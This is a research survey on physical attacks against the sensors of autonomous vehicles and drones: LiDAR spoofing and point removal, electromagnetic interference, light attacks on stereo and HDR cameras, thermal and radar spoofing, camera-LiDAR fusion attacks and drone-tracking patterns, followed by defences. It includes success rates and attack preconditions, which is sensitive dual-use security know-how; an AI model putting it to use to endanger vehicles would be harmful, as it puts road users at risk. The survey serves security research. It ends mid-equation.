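The attack in *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for a precise pattern by making real points disappear. The sensor or the driving software discards points that seem very close, usually within a metre, because they tend to come from rain or from the vehicle itself. As in Hau and colleagues' simulated attack, a strong false echo replaces the real one, but here it appears to come from inside this zone. The filter therefore removes it, leaving no points where the object was.

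This attack still requires synchronisation with the LiDAR, but the attacker doesn't need the detector's parameters or output. In indoor tests on a VLP-16, it reliably removed every point across 45 degrees, a gap 7.7 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres. It also worked outdoors with the device up to 10 metres away. The researchers report a 92.7% success rate in removing 90% of an obstacle's points when the target vehicle was moving at 5 kilometres per hour.

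### Nine LiDARs instead of one

The studies of 2019, 2020 and 2022 all used the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) examined nine LiDARs, including newer ones with random pulse timing or pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers had added both features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another.

With better equipment, the researchers produced more than 6,000 false points on the VLP-16, across more than 80 degrees. They could draw the outline of a car or a person, and even text. An attacker with this much control could inject a complete car without exploiting a weakness in the detector, which the 2019 and 2020 studies had assumed was necessary.

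In the same measurements, such control was possible only on the VLP-16. The VLP-32c, another older model, fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. Random timing shifts false points away from their intended distances, typically by 1.5 to 110 metres in the LiDARs tested.

The table shows results for seven of the sensors. The removal figures are for an attack that floods the sensor with rapid pulses and needs no synchronisation.

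| LiDAR | Feature | Typical shift from random timing | Most false points added | Points removed within the affected angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Fixed sequence | None | 6,523 | 78% |
| VLP-32c | Two lasers at once | None | 9,711 | 72% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 26 m | 19,182 | 80% |
| RealSense L515 | Random timing | 7.5 m | 321 | 91% |
| Helios | Random timing | 1.5 m | 3,203 | 25% |
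| OS1-32 | Random timing, unusual wavelength | 33 m | 28 | 44%, across less than 1 degree |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | None | 113 | 2% |

The OS1-32 resisted the attack mainly because the researchers could not obtain a laser of the right wavelength. The low figure for the Helios is partly due to its very wide vertical view. Near the centre of that view, the attack removed about as many points as it did on other sensors.

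Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues used the measured errors to simulate the injection of a false car. Five detectors trained on KITTI reported the car in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, and in 16% to 34% on average with it. The training data mattered just as much. With random timing, PointPillars still reported the car in every case when trained on nuScenes, but in only 16% when trained on the Waymo dataset. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, so a few scattered points were enough. This sensitivity also made it harder to hide a real car from it.

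Flooding a LiDAR with laser pulses masks the real echoes and leaves points at random distances. Randomizing the LiDAR's pulse timing doesn't help much, because some false light is always arriving. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed five real cars for more than 10 seconds, in all 100 frames.

Fingerprinting was the exception. About 100 false points still passed the XT32's check by chance. In simulation, these worked almost as well as a full pattern for injecting a fake car, because detectors accept sparse patterns as cars. But removing 100 points rarely hides a car that has many more. In the simulations, the XT32's fingerprinting reduced the success of removal attacks by 63% on average compared with the VLP-16.

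### At driving speed

Fingerprinting lost much of this advantage in the next study, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used partial knowledge of a LiDAR's scan timing to concentrate the flood of pulses on the part of the scan containing the target. In stationary tests, this adaptive attack removed every point across 20 degrees on the Hesai AT128 and 96% on the XT32, compared with at most about 20% for ordinary flooding. Across 60 degrees, it removed 38% on the XT32. The Livox Mid-360, which also has fingerprinting, failed even against ordinary flooding.

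Nonaka and colleagues designed their fingerprinting method on the assumption that an attacker may know how it works but can't predict the random values chosen for each pulse.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also tested the attacks on a moving car. By their count, no earlier physical test had covered more than 15 metres or used a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per hour relative to the attacker. In their test, a person drove the car along a private road while the team used a roadside device to try to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The runs began with the car about 110 metres away, and the team did four at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour.

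The next table gives the results at 60 kilometres per hour for two LiDARs, each with its own detector. "Missed" is the share of cases without an attack in which the detector failed to find the pedestrian.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, missed | Horizon, attack success | AT128, missed | AT128, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
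| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

There is strong evidence that the attack works against the Horizon, which has random timing. The researchers give the braking distance at this speed as 20 metres, not counting reaction time, and the pedestrian was almost always missing from the detections until the vehicle was that close. Higher speeds didn't weaken the attack.

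For the AT128, which has fingerprinting, the attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres, its success rate was no higher than the detector's normal miss rate, so the 50% is almost no evidence of the attack's effect. The researchers attribute the decline at shorter distances mainly to the roadside device, which sometimes failed to register the LiDAR's light and so did not respond.

The researchers also created a false wall in front of a car fitted with a VLP-32c LiDAR. At 60 kilometres per hour, the wall had an average of 1,016 points at a distance of 20 to 30 metres, but only 248 at 50 to 60 metres. The VLP-32c's paired lasers prevent fine control of a shape, but a flat wall needs little such control. Separate tests at 5 and 15 kilometres per hour examined how a vehicle driven by its own software responded.

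### Electromagnetic interference with LiDAR

False signals can also enter a LiDAR's electronics without passing through its optics. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2025), Jin, Jiang and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to do this and identified three vulnerable parts: the circuit that receives the laser echo, the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's own condition, and the mechanism that steers the beam. Interference in the receiving circuit can resemble an echo, while a false reading from a monitoring sensor can make the LiDAR shut itself down.

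Jin and colleagues report using electromagnetic interference to add points, remove points and switch a sensor off in tests on five commercial LiDARs. The sensors were vulnerable despite strict electromagnetic compatibility testing. An optical filter can't block the interference, but metal shielding and distance can weaken it. How well the attack works therefore depends on each model's layout and shielding, which datasheets rarely describe.

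### LiDAR localisation

False points can move a vehicle's estimated position even if no detector reports a false object. Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024) measured how random spoofing changes a point cloud, then simulated its effect on scan-matching SLAM. The vertical position was especially vulnerable, because the road and sky contain few features that fix it. The attacker does not need the LiDAR's exact timing but has little control over the direction of the error.

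Targeted spoofing exploits the geometry of a particular place. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a score for how strongly the estimated position depends on each point in a scan. In tests on real ground vehicles, the spoofing caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical traffic lane, in three widely used localisation algorithms.

*D-SLAMSpoof* extends the attack to places with many distinctive features by injecting false shapes that change over time. This takes more control than removing points, so the attacker must know the LiDAR's scan pattern. The paper suggests that relaying the LiDAR's own pulses might avoid the need for exact timing, but leaves this to future work.

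An error of several metres in the LiDAR estimate doesn't necessarily put the vehicle in the wrong lane. In the attack paths that Zhang and colleagues trace, LiDAR spoofing causes a localisation error only if LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion. A vehicle with accurate wheel sensors and satellite positioning might reject a sudden jump, but a slow drift would be harder to recognise.

### False obstacles for a drone's stereo camera

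A bright light usually blinds a camera, but two lights can also make a stereo camera misjudge distance. Stereo software treats matching spots in the left and right images as coming from the same source. In *DoubleStar* (2022), Zhou, Yan and others used two lights so that the software paired the image of one with the image of the other. They also used lens flare, the bright spots that form when light reflects between the elements of a lens.

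Suppose a drone's two cameras are 10 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A light 20 metres away should have a disparity of 5 pixels. If the software instead pairs two spots that are 25 pixels apart, it calculates a distance of 4 metres and registers an obstacle where there is none.

The attack created false depth on two commercial stereo cameras at up to 15 metres at night and 8 metres in daylight, when the added light stands out less. In flight tests, it repeatedly made a commercial drone stop suddenly or drift away. These tests are stronger evidence of a physical consequence than a false depth map, because the drone's own obstacle-avoidance software controlled the flight. The attacker didn't need to know how that software worked, but had to keep the light on the cameras as the drone moved.

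### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

Many cameras combine several exposures to record bright and dark areas in one image, a method called high dynamic range (HDR). The software assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. For example, a surface that produces 10 units of signal per millisecond should give 10 units in a 1-millisecond exposure and 80 in an 8-millisecond one. If a flash adds 100 units to the longer exposure only, the software has to combine two inconsistent brightness values, 22.5 units per millisecond from the longer exposure and 10 from the shorter one.

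Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on eight cameras in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, and the results varied widely. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro became extremely dark, as did 33.7% of those from a Wyze security camera. Other cameras produced overexposed images, glare or lower contrast. On the Wyze camera, the attack triggered a low-visibility response in all 10 trials, while continuous light and flashes at random frequencies never did. This is good evidence that the pattern of the flashes caused the response, not just their brightness.

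The attack works only if the light reaches the lens and its pulses affect some exposures more than others. The attacker doesn't need to know the exposure times or synchronise exactly with the camera. In simulation, the effect was strongest in dim surroundings, at short distances and with the light aimed almost straight at the camera. The attack doesn't apply to cameras that capture the whole brightness range in one exposure.

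The researchers tested a stationary comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The area around a traffic cone became severely dark in 23.0% of frames. The display also stopped showing the planned path or a blocked path, although the researchers don't attribute this to any particular part of the software. The test measured loss of visibility and did not measure errors in the estimated distance to the cone.

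### Heat and thermal cameras

Some vehicles and drones carry thermal cameras for use at night and in fog. These cameras record a much wider range of values than an ordinary 8-bit image can hold, so they compress them. If a scene spans 30 degrees Celsius and the camera spreads this range evenly over 256 brightness levels, a pedestrian 5 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by about 43 levels. If a hot object widens the range to 190 degrees, the difference shrinks to 7 levels. Thermal cameras normally use methods that preserve contrast better, but Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues found in *The Heat is On* (2026) that a common method behaves much like even spreading in scenes with many different temperatures.

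Researchers identified two other weaknesses in thermal cameras. The cameras recalibrate every few minutes, and the correction can include the shape of a heat source that stays in view. A false shape then appears in the image and may remain for minutes after the source has gone. The lens can also produce ghost images in the shape of the source.

The tests covered three cameras, three object detectors and two systems that combine thermal and ordinary images. On a driving dataset, the compression weakness cut mean average precision for pedestrians by up to 50%. In driving tests at up to 40 kilometres per hour, the detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases, and up to 91% of attempts to create false obstacles succeeded.

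The attacker doesn't need access to the detector, but has to know how the camera compresses images and how often it recalibrates. Manuals often contain this information. The calibration attack also takes time, so it suits a vehicle waiting in traffic better than one driving past. A single thermal camera doesn't measure distance, so a false pedestrian gets a position only if the software estimates one or takes it from another sensor.

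### Radar: known and estimated waveforms

A radar attacker who transmits a false chirp has to match the victim's waveform, and early studies usually assumed that the attacker knew it. Two later attacks removed the need for this knowledge in different ways.

mmSpoof, which Vennam and others presented in 2023, reflects the victim's own chirps and shifts their frequency. The reflected signal already has the right slope and timing, so the device doesn't have to synchronise with the radar. A frequency shift Δf changes the measured distance by

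ΔR = cΔf / (2S)

where S is the slope of the chirp. With the slope of 15 megahertz per microsecond used in earlier examples, a shift of 1 megahertz adds 10 metres. The attacker must estimate S to choose a particular distance, but a small error does little harm. If the estimate is wrong by 1%, the added distance is wrong by about 10 centimetres.

MadRadar, a 2024 attack by Hunt and others, estimates the victim radar's settings from its transmissions and then sends a false signal. The same error matters much more here. If the false chirp's slope is wrong by 1%, its frequency drifts from the victim's by 1.5 megahertz over 10 microseconds. The false echo then spreads over about 15 metres in range instead of forming a sharp peak, and the radar may not register it as an object.

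A transmitter gives an attacker more freedom than passive surfaces on vehicles, which can only change the echo that the radar would receive anyway. MadRadar can add, move or hide an object, while earlier work had mostly added false ones. MadRadar demonstrates the attack with a working prototype, and mmSpoof tests its own on commercial radars in driving scenarios.

The direction of a false radar object is harder to control than its distance, because the phase differences between the radar's antennas depend on where the signal comes from. A single roadside device therefore tends to create objects in its own direction, even if it imitates the radar's chirp accurately.

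### Knowledge of the sensor

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues call synchronised LiDAR attacks white-box and unsynchronised ones black-box. They use these terms for the attacker's knowledge of the scan pattern, not of a neural network. Sun and colleagues' attack is white-box for the sensor by that definition, although it is black-box for the detector. Most of the attacks in the table below need no access to the perception model, so calling them all "black-box" would hide the differences that determine whether they work.

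| Attack | Knowledge of the perception model | Knowledge of the sensor | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao, Zhou and colleagues, false car | Full | Exact firing sequence | Number of false points |
| Sun and colleagues, false car | None | Exact firing sequence | Number of false points |
| Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, removal | The software's minimum distance | Exact firing sequence | Random timing |
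| Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, flooding | None | Wavelength | Fingerprinting |
| Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, adaptive flooding | None | Scan timing | Receiving the LiDAR's light |
| DoubleStar | None | Use of stereo vision | Daylight and distance |
| Domeke and colleagues, pulsed light | None | Use of successive exposures | Surrounding light, distance and direction |
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues, heat | None | Image processing and calibration interval | A hot source in view, sometimes for minutes |
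| MadRadar | None | Estimated from the radar's signals | Accuracy of the estimate |

A bench test can show whether a sensor accepts the false signal, but it largely avoids the problem of aiming. An aiming error of 1 degree moves a beam by 17 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres and by 1.9 metres at 110 metres. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour also moves 1.7 metres between scans if its LiDAR completes 10 scans a second.

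Sato, Suzuki and colleagues showed that a device can overcome this on a flat, straight road when the LiDAR's height is known. They did not test bends, slopes or traffic that blocks the line of sight. Their device followed one LiDAR. They expect that several devices could attack several sensors at once, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures unknown to outsiders.

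The pulsed-light test has a similar limitation. OpenPilot's camera stood still, so the 23% of dark frames doesn't show how many would be consecutive as a car approached and passed the light. Isolated dark frames might have little effect on a tracker, but a car moving at 60 kilometres per hour would travel 17 metres during one second of continuous darkness.

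## Tests on complete vehicles and drones

A perception error changes how a vehicle moves only if it persists through fusion, tracking, prediction and planning, and concerns something near the vehicle's path. Most experiments measure only the effect on the sensor data or the detector's output. Tests on complete systems also measure the effect on braking, steering or rotor control.

### The error-propagation graph

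Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and drew the attacks as graphs. Each node is a physical attack (such as false laser light), an error inside the system (such as a box around a car that isn't there) or a physical consequence (such as hard braking). Arrows connect the nodes, and each has a condition that must hold before the error can pass along it. An arrow can start from several nodes, because some errors require two failures at once, such as the camera and the LiDAR both missing the same object.

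Most of the conditions refer to four attributes of an error.

| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker doesn't control the error | The error is roughly the intended one | The attacker controls it exactly and reliably |
| Continuity | One frame | Several frames, with gaps | Every frame |
| Intensity | Looks like an ordinary fault | Noticeable, with limited effect | Clearly larger than an ordinary fault |
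| Distance from the vehicle | Needs an immediate response | Will matter soon | No direct influence |

Two other attributes are whether the victim vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time. Fixed rules link the attributes to the conditions. For example, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames has medium continuity at best, and an error can cause hard braking or a collision only if it is close to a moving vehicle.

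Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen other researchers each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every point, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs contain no probabilities, so they show which conditions an attack has to meet but not how often it meets them.

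### From a false obstacle to the brake

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a LiDAR spoofing attack that creates a false car ahead. On the short path through the graph, the detector detects a car directly in front, fusion keeps the detection and the planner brakes. The false car must be very close for this to work, and a real car at that distance would return a dense cluster of points. Zhang and colleagues consider false objects within 5 metres difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors.

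The longer path goes through tracking and prediction. The false car is farther away and changes position from scan to scan, so the tracker assigns it an identity and a velocity. If it is 40 metres ahead and the gap appears to shrink by 10 metres per second, a three-second prediction puts it 10 metres away, and the planner may brake even though the current gap is still 40 metres. The attacker doesn't need to place points close to the vehicle, but has to keep the false car's movement consistent over many frames. Both paths require sensor fusion to give the LiDAR more weight than the camera.

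Other errors affect planning less directly. Detecting an obstacle late causes a collision only at certain relative speeds, and a wrong prediction of another car's path matters only if that path crosses the vehicle's own. Attacks that cause these errors may need a carefully arranged traffic scene to have any effect.

### How tracking changes the odds

A tracker treats false objects and missing ones differently. Suppose it confirms a new object after detecting it in at least three of five frames, and drops a known object after missing it in five frames running. If the attack causes an error in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chances are

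P(false object confirmed) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

P(real object dropped) = p⁵

| Chance of an error in each frame | False object confirmed within 5 frames | Real object missing for 5 given frames | At least one 5-frame gap in 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 1% | 16% |

The tracker therefore helps a false object persist when it is detected only intermittently, but it also fills in most gaps in the detection of a real object, which makes real objects harder to hide. In the graphs, creating a false object generally requires only medium continuity, while hiding a real one requires high continuity.

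The last column shows that a longer approach gives the attacker more chances. A LiDAR that completes ten scans a second takes three seconds to record thirty frames. But failing to detect an object early in the approach does little harm if the vehicle detects it again with enough room to stop.

Errors in neighbouring frames are correlated, because the frames share almost the same distance, viewing angle and lighting. If an attack works in every frame of some approaches and in no frame of others, an error rate of 0.4 means that the object is hidden for all five frames in 40% of approaches, compared with 1% if the frames were independent. At high error rates, the same pattern makes a false object less likely to be confirmed. At an error rate of 0.8, the chance falls from 94% to 80%.

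### What driving software filters out

Researchers often build a test system by connecting a published detector, tracker and predictor, but complete driving software has further steps that can stop an error. Zhang and colleagues give examples from Baidu's Apollo, which has a neural network that predicts the paths of other vehicles. Earlier studies had shown this network was vulnerable, but Apollo uses it only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, the prediction depends mainly on the lanes.

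Apollo also smooths the measured path of each object and may skip prediction if the object is moving too slowly. In a published attack, Lou and others placed objects around a parked car, which caused small errors in the car's detected position. The predictor treated these errors as movement, and the vehicle under attack braked to let the parked car go. According to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo would not predict a path for a stationary car, so the errors would have no further effect. The attack could still work against software that does not filter out slow objects.

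### Does sensor fusion stop these attacks?

Zhang and colleagues list 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only 4 of which had been tested on systems that use sensor fusion. Most of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues surveyed likewise tested attacks on a single type of sensor.

The effect of fusion depends on how the software settles disagreements between sensors. Suppose an attack misleads the LiDAR in 80% of frames, and the camera independently makes the same mistake in 10%. If the software accepts an object only when both sensors report it, a false object appears in 8% of frames, but a real object disappears in 82%, because either sensor can miss it. If the software accepts an object that either sensor reports, a false object appears in 82% of frames and a real one disappears in 8%. Fusion networks weigh the evidence in more complicated ways, but a system that readily ignores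 one sensor still makes more errors of one kind or the other.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the best evidence that fusion helps. The simulated attack was ordinary LiDAR spoofing, which adds the points of a false car without regard to the camera image. It generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion networks. The fourth, EPNet, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even on unaltered KITTI scenes.

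#### The frustum attack

The same researchers then designed an attack that places false LiDAR points in line with a real car in the camera image, so that the two sensors appear to agree. A single image doesn't fix distance, so the detected car could be anywhere in a frustum, here a pyramid-shaped region that spreads out from the camera through the edges of the detected box. False points anywhere in this region line up with the car. For a car 1.8 metres wide at a distance of 25 metres, the region is 2.3 metres wide at 32 metres.

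In one example, a real car 25 metres away had 238 LiDAR points. Adding 20 false points about 7 metres behind it caused a fusion network to place the car's bounding box at the false position. The camera had correctly detected a car, but the network matched that detection with the false points.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detectors, three using LiDAR alone and four using fusion. For cars 15 to 40 metres away, they could create a false object in nearly every case. At 35 metres, they could also hide about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet. The attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is but does not need access to the model. Randomly scattered points worked about as well as points copied from a real car.

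These figures are the attacker's best case. The researchers counted a car as vulnerable if any of the tested combinations of distance and number of points succeeded, whereas a real attacker would have to choose one without knowing whether it would work. In a physical test, they produced false points at controlled distances behind a real car, including a moving one. They did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the spoofing device and the target car moving. The test also used the VLP-16, which is easier to spoof than many newer LiDARs.

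#### One object for both sensors

The frustum attack leaves the camera data unaltered, whereas Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to mislead the camera and LiDAR at once in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Fusion can correct an error if at least one sensor remains reliable, but an object's shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR points.

The search uses differentiable rendering, as in the attacks on LiDAR alone, but for both sensors at once. It starts with an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjusts its shape to make both detection networks miss it, accounting for the sensors' different positions on the car. The researchers used a smooth approximation of the step that groups LiDAR points into cells, so that the search had gradients to follow.

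Three types of object were each tested in 100 KITTI scenes, using the fusion software in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time. It was white-box and also assumed that the attacker had camera and LiDAR recordings of the intended road. Objects designed for one fusion method worked on others about 75% of the time.

The physical evidence is more limited. A LiDAR mounted on a vehicle missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The researchers tested the camera and LiDAR together only at miniature scale. There, the object evaded detection by both in 85% to 90% of 20 random positions. A miniature scene reproduces some of the geometry of a full-size road, but not its changing light or a moving vehicle.

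#### Weighing the evidence on fusion

The frustum attack supports Khan and colleagues' argument that fusion rules are a target, because the camera's correct detection helps the false LiDAR points deceive the system. Khan and colleagues also cite work by Zhu and others on objects that interfere with LiDAR, cameras and radar at once, so adding a third type of sensor doesn't rule out all three failing together.

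Zhang and colleagues, however, cite benchmarks in which fusion improved resistance to attacks on one sensor, and the low success rates of ordinary spoofing are consistent with those results. Attacks that defeat fusion also have stricter requirements. The frustum attack needs a real object in the right direction, and Cao and colleagues' object works best when the attacker has full knowledge of the fusion software. A success rate measured on a LiDAR detector alone therefore probably overstates the danger to a car with a well-designed fusion system, but the size of the overstatement depends on whether the attacker has allowed for the camera.

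### Closed-loop simulation and commercial cars

In a closed-loop test, unlike a test on recorded data, the vehicle's response changes what its sensors record next. If the software brakes, the next frame shows the obstacle from farther away than if the vehicle had not braked, and an attack that worked at the original distance may fail.

Cao and colleagues ran Apollo in a driving simulator with their altered traffic cone on the road. The simulated car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but never hit an ordinary one. This is good evidence that the cone's shape caused the collisions, rather than a general weakness in detecting cones. However, the sensors were simulated and the attacker knew the details of the software, so more runs of this kind cannot show how often the attack would work with real sensors.

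Hallyburton and colleagues also simulated a vehicle controlled by Apollo. They misled its tracking and control at short and long range by moving the false points consistently over time. This result is stronger evidence of danger than a false box in one frame, but they assumed that an attacker could keep the points in the right place while the vehicles moved.

Apollo and Autoware suit such experiments because researchers can read and run their code. A commercial car may use different networks and fusion rules, which are usually secret. Cao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy or rent the same model of car and reverse-engineer its perception software, as researchers have done with Tesla's Autopilot. Even then, the attacker would need an object designed for that software, or an existing one that also fooled it.

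Commercial cars may also have a separate automatic emergency brake that uses radar or ultrasonic sensors and could stop the car after the main system misses an obstacle. Cao and colleagues argue that such a brake would not always prevent a crash. They cite a study in which emergency brakes in popular car models failed to avoid a collision 60% of the time, and add that a following car might hit a vehicle that stops suddenly.

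Such failures also make a control test essential. If a car hit an ordinary test obstacle in 60% of runs and an altered one in 70%, the attack would have raised the collision rate by only 10 percentage points. The earlier pulsed-light test used a commercial device, the comma 3X, but did not measure how a moving car would respond.

### How often drones meet an attack's preconditions

An attack that works on one drone may fail on another with a different receiver or settings. In *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) measured how often real drones and other robotic vehicles meet the conditions that an attack requires. They studied six types of attack, each in the version that earlier researchers had demonstrated and in a worst-case version where the attacker could, for example, disrupt every sensor of a given type.

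The attacks involved satellite positioning, inertial sensors, magnetic sensors, the wiring that carries sensor data, and downward-facing cameras that measure movement over the ground. None involved LiDAR, radar or the cameras that detect obstacles, so the study is mainly about how a vehicle estimates its own motion and position.

At first, Kim and colleagues could reproduce only 6 of the 12 attacks. In one failed test, they sent false GPS signals, but the vehicle's estimated position did not change. Its receiver also used other satellite systems, and the false movement did not match its inertial sensor readings. The attack worked after the researchers installed a GPS-only receiver and changed the software to give its readings more weight.

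They then built a program, RVProber, to look for such preconditions. It simulates the same journey with and without false sensor data while varying the type of vehicle, its sensors, software, settings, flight mode or surroundings. Comparing the two runs separates the attack's effect from problems such as wind or poor satellite reception. The attacks needed an average of 4.4 types of precondition, many of which the original papers had not reported. With the right conditions and carefully adjusted signals, 11 of the 12 attacks succeeded.

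Kim and colleagues compared these conditions with 30,059 logs from users of two open-source control programs, PX4 and ArduPilot. On average, 57.08% of the recorded configurations were vulnerable to an attack. An attacker's success rate would also depend on the chance of getting close enough with suitable equipment, which this percentage does not measure.

The share of vehicles affected also varies widely around the average. The worst-case versions of satellite spoofing and sound interference could crash 58% and 64% of the ArduPilot vehicles in the sample, but the versions that researchers had demonstrated could crash none. These percentages are based on a small sample of 101 ArduPilot logs. Projecting images onto the ground to mislead a downward-facing camera could affect only 0.64% of PX4 configurations, partly because few drones use such cameras to navigate.

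An attacker who knew a vehicle's configuration and could choose the most suitable attack was able to crash 77.1% of PX4 vehicles in the analysis, compared with an average of 25.5% for one who didn't know the configuration.

Redundant sensors often helped. When the researchers disrupted one or two of a drone's three gyroscopes, its estimated roll angle was briefly wrong by up to 20 degrees, but the software switched to an unaffected sensor and recovered. Sound interference that crashed a drone had no serious effect on a ground vehicle, which doesn't have to balance. However, four of the attacks succeeded because of flaws in the logic meant to handle sensor failures.

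### Drones that follow a person

Some consumer drones are designed to use a camera to follow a chosen person at a constant distance. Many do this by keeping the bounding box around the person the same size in the image. As the pinhole camera formula shows, the box shrinks when the person moves away, so the drone flies forward until the box regains its original size.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, found that a printed umbrella could exploit this method. The pattern makes the tracker draw a box around only part of the umbrella. If the box is a fraction r of its proper height, the drone settles at

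Z = rZ₀

where Z₀ is the starting distance. For example, a drone that starts 12 metres away and sees a box at 60% of its proper height moves to 7.2 metres. It stops there if r stays the same. To bring it closer, the researchers designed patterns in which the tracked area shrinks further as the drone approaches. They call this a distance-pulling attack, and point out that the "attacker" could be someone defending themselves against a stalker's drone.

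#### White-box tests

The researchers designed patterns for four tracking networks. In digital tests, patterns designed for an approaching drone had an average score of 53.6%, compared with 33.9% for patterns designed without accounting for the approach. The higher score fell to 34.0% when both the person and the place were new. The scores average success over many thresholds for the tracker's box size and confidence, so they are not the share of drones that would come closer.

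For a physical test, the researchers built a drone with its own tracking software, and an operator carried it rather than flying it. The operator started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and walked forward each time until the tracking box returned to its original size. Patterns designed for an approaching drone brought it to within half a metre every time, while the other patterns never did.

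The reported success at longer thresholds is less informative, because some trials had started within 9 metres, the distance that all six patterns reached in every trial. Carrying the drone by hand also excluded the effects of wind, momentum and flight-control delays. The test shows that the changing box could guide a drone towards the umbrella, but it does not show that a drone flying autonomously would follow the same path.

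#### Commercial drones

Xie and colleagues then tested three commercial drones in actual flight, without access to their tracking software. Each made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

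The rates are uncertain because there were so few flights. If the flights were independent, six successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%. The results still show that the attack can change the flight of an unmodified commercial drone, which a test on a separate tracking network could not establish.

A screen recording from the DJI Mini 4 Pro's controller supports the explanation. It showed the tracking box shrink to a small part of the umbrella while the drone descended and flew forward at 5 metres per second. In one demonstration flight, the researchers also caught the drone with a net after it had come closer.

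Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones. An umbrella alone was therefore not enough, and the other designs transferred poorly. The successful pattern looked like a standing person and came from the version that was not designed specifically for approaching drones. In digital tests on the network used to create it, this pattern scored 42.0%, slightly below the 46.3% for a photograph of the tracked person. It may therefore have worked as much because of its human shape as because of the optimisation.

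The two lighter drones were the only ones to come within collision range. Xie and colleagues suspect that these drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker's state, but they could not inspect the software. The lighter drones also started only about 2 metres away, so they had much less distance to cover and less time to recover from a wrong bounding box.

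## Tests of defences

Most defences try to take away an ability that the attacker relies on. Random pulse timing and fingerprinting make it harder to imitate a LiDAR's echoes, sensor fusion can correct an error in one sensor, and changes to stereo matching stop repeating patterns from producing false depths. Other defences work on the recorded data, either by checking a detected object against the geometry of light or earlier scans, or by making the network less sensitive to small changes. Published detection rates often exceed 90%, but they usually come from the researchers who designed the defence, and several fell sharply when other researchers changed the attack or the dataset.

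### Checks on physical consistency

Sparse false points can pass for a nearby car because detectors ignore what the missing points imply. Sun and colleagues, who exposed this weakness in 2020, also proposed a defence called CARLO. A laser pulse that returns from a point must have crossed empty space to get there, so the software can mark everything between the LiDAR and that point as free. A real car stops nearly all the pulses that reach it, and most of its bounding box lies behind the points. Between a few dozen false points, the other pulses pass straight through. CARLO therefore calculates

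f = free volume inside the box / total volume of the box

and rejects the car if f is too high. The full calculation takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, as long as a whole scan for a LiDAR that completes ten a second. CARLO starts with a quicker test, which counts how many of the points in the car's direction lie behind the box. Only doubtful cases go on to the full calculation, which brings the average down to 8.5 milliseconds.

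Sun and colleagues added false cars, each made of up to 200 LiDAR points, to KITTI scenes, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. The defence CARLO cut the success rate of the strongest attacks from more than 95% to below 9.5%. It also slightly improved ordinary detection by removing some of the detectors' own mistakes, such as a flower bed detected as a car.

The method suits cars better than pedestrians and cyclists, which return far fewer points. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, look behind the object instead. For an object of height h at distance d, and a LiDAR mounted at height H, the shadow on the ground has the length

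l = dh / (H − h)

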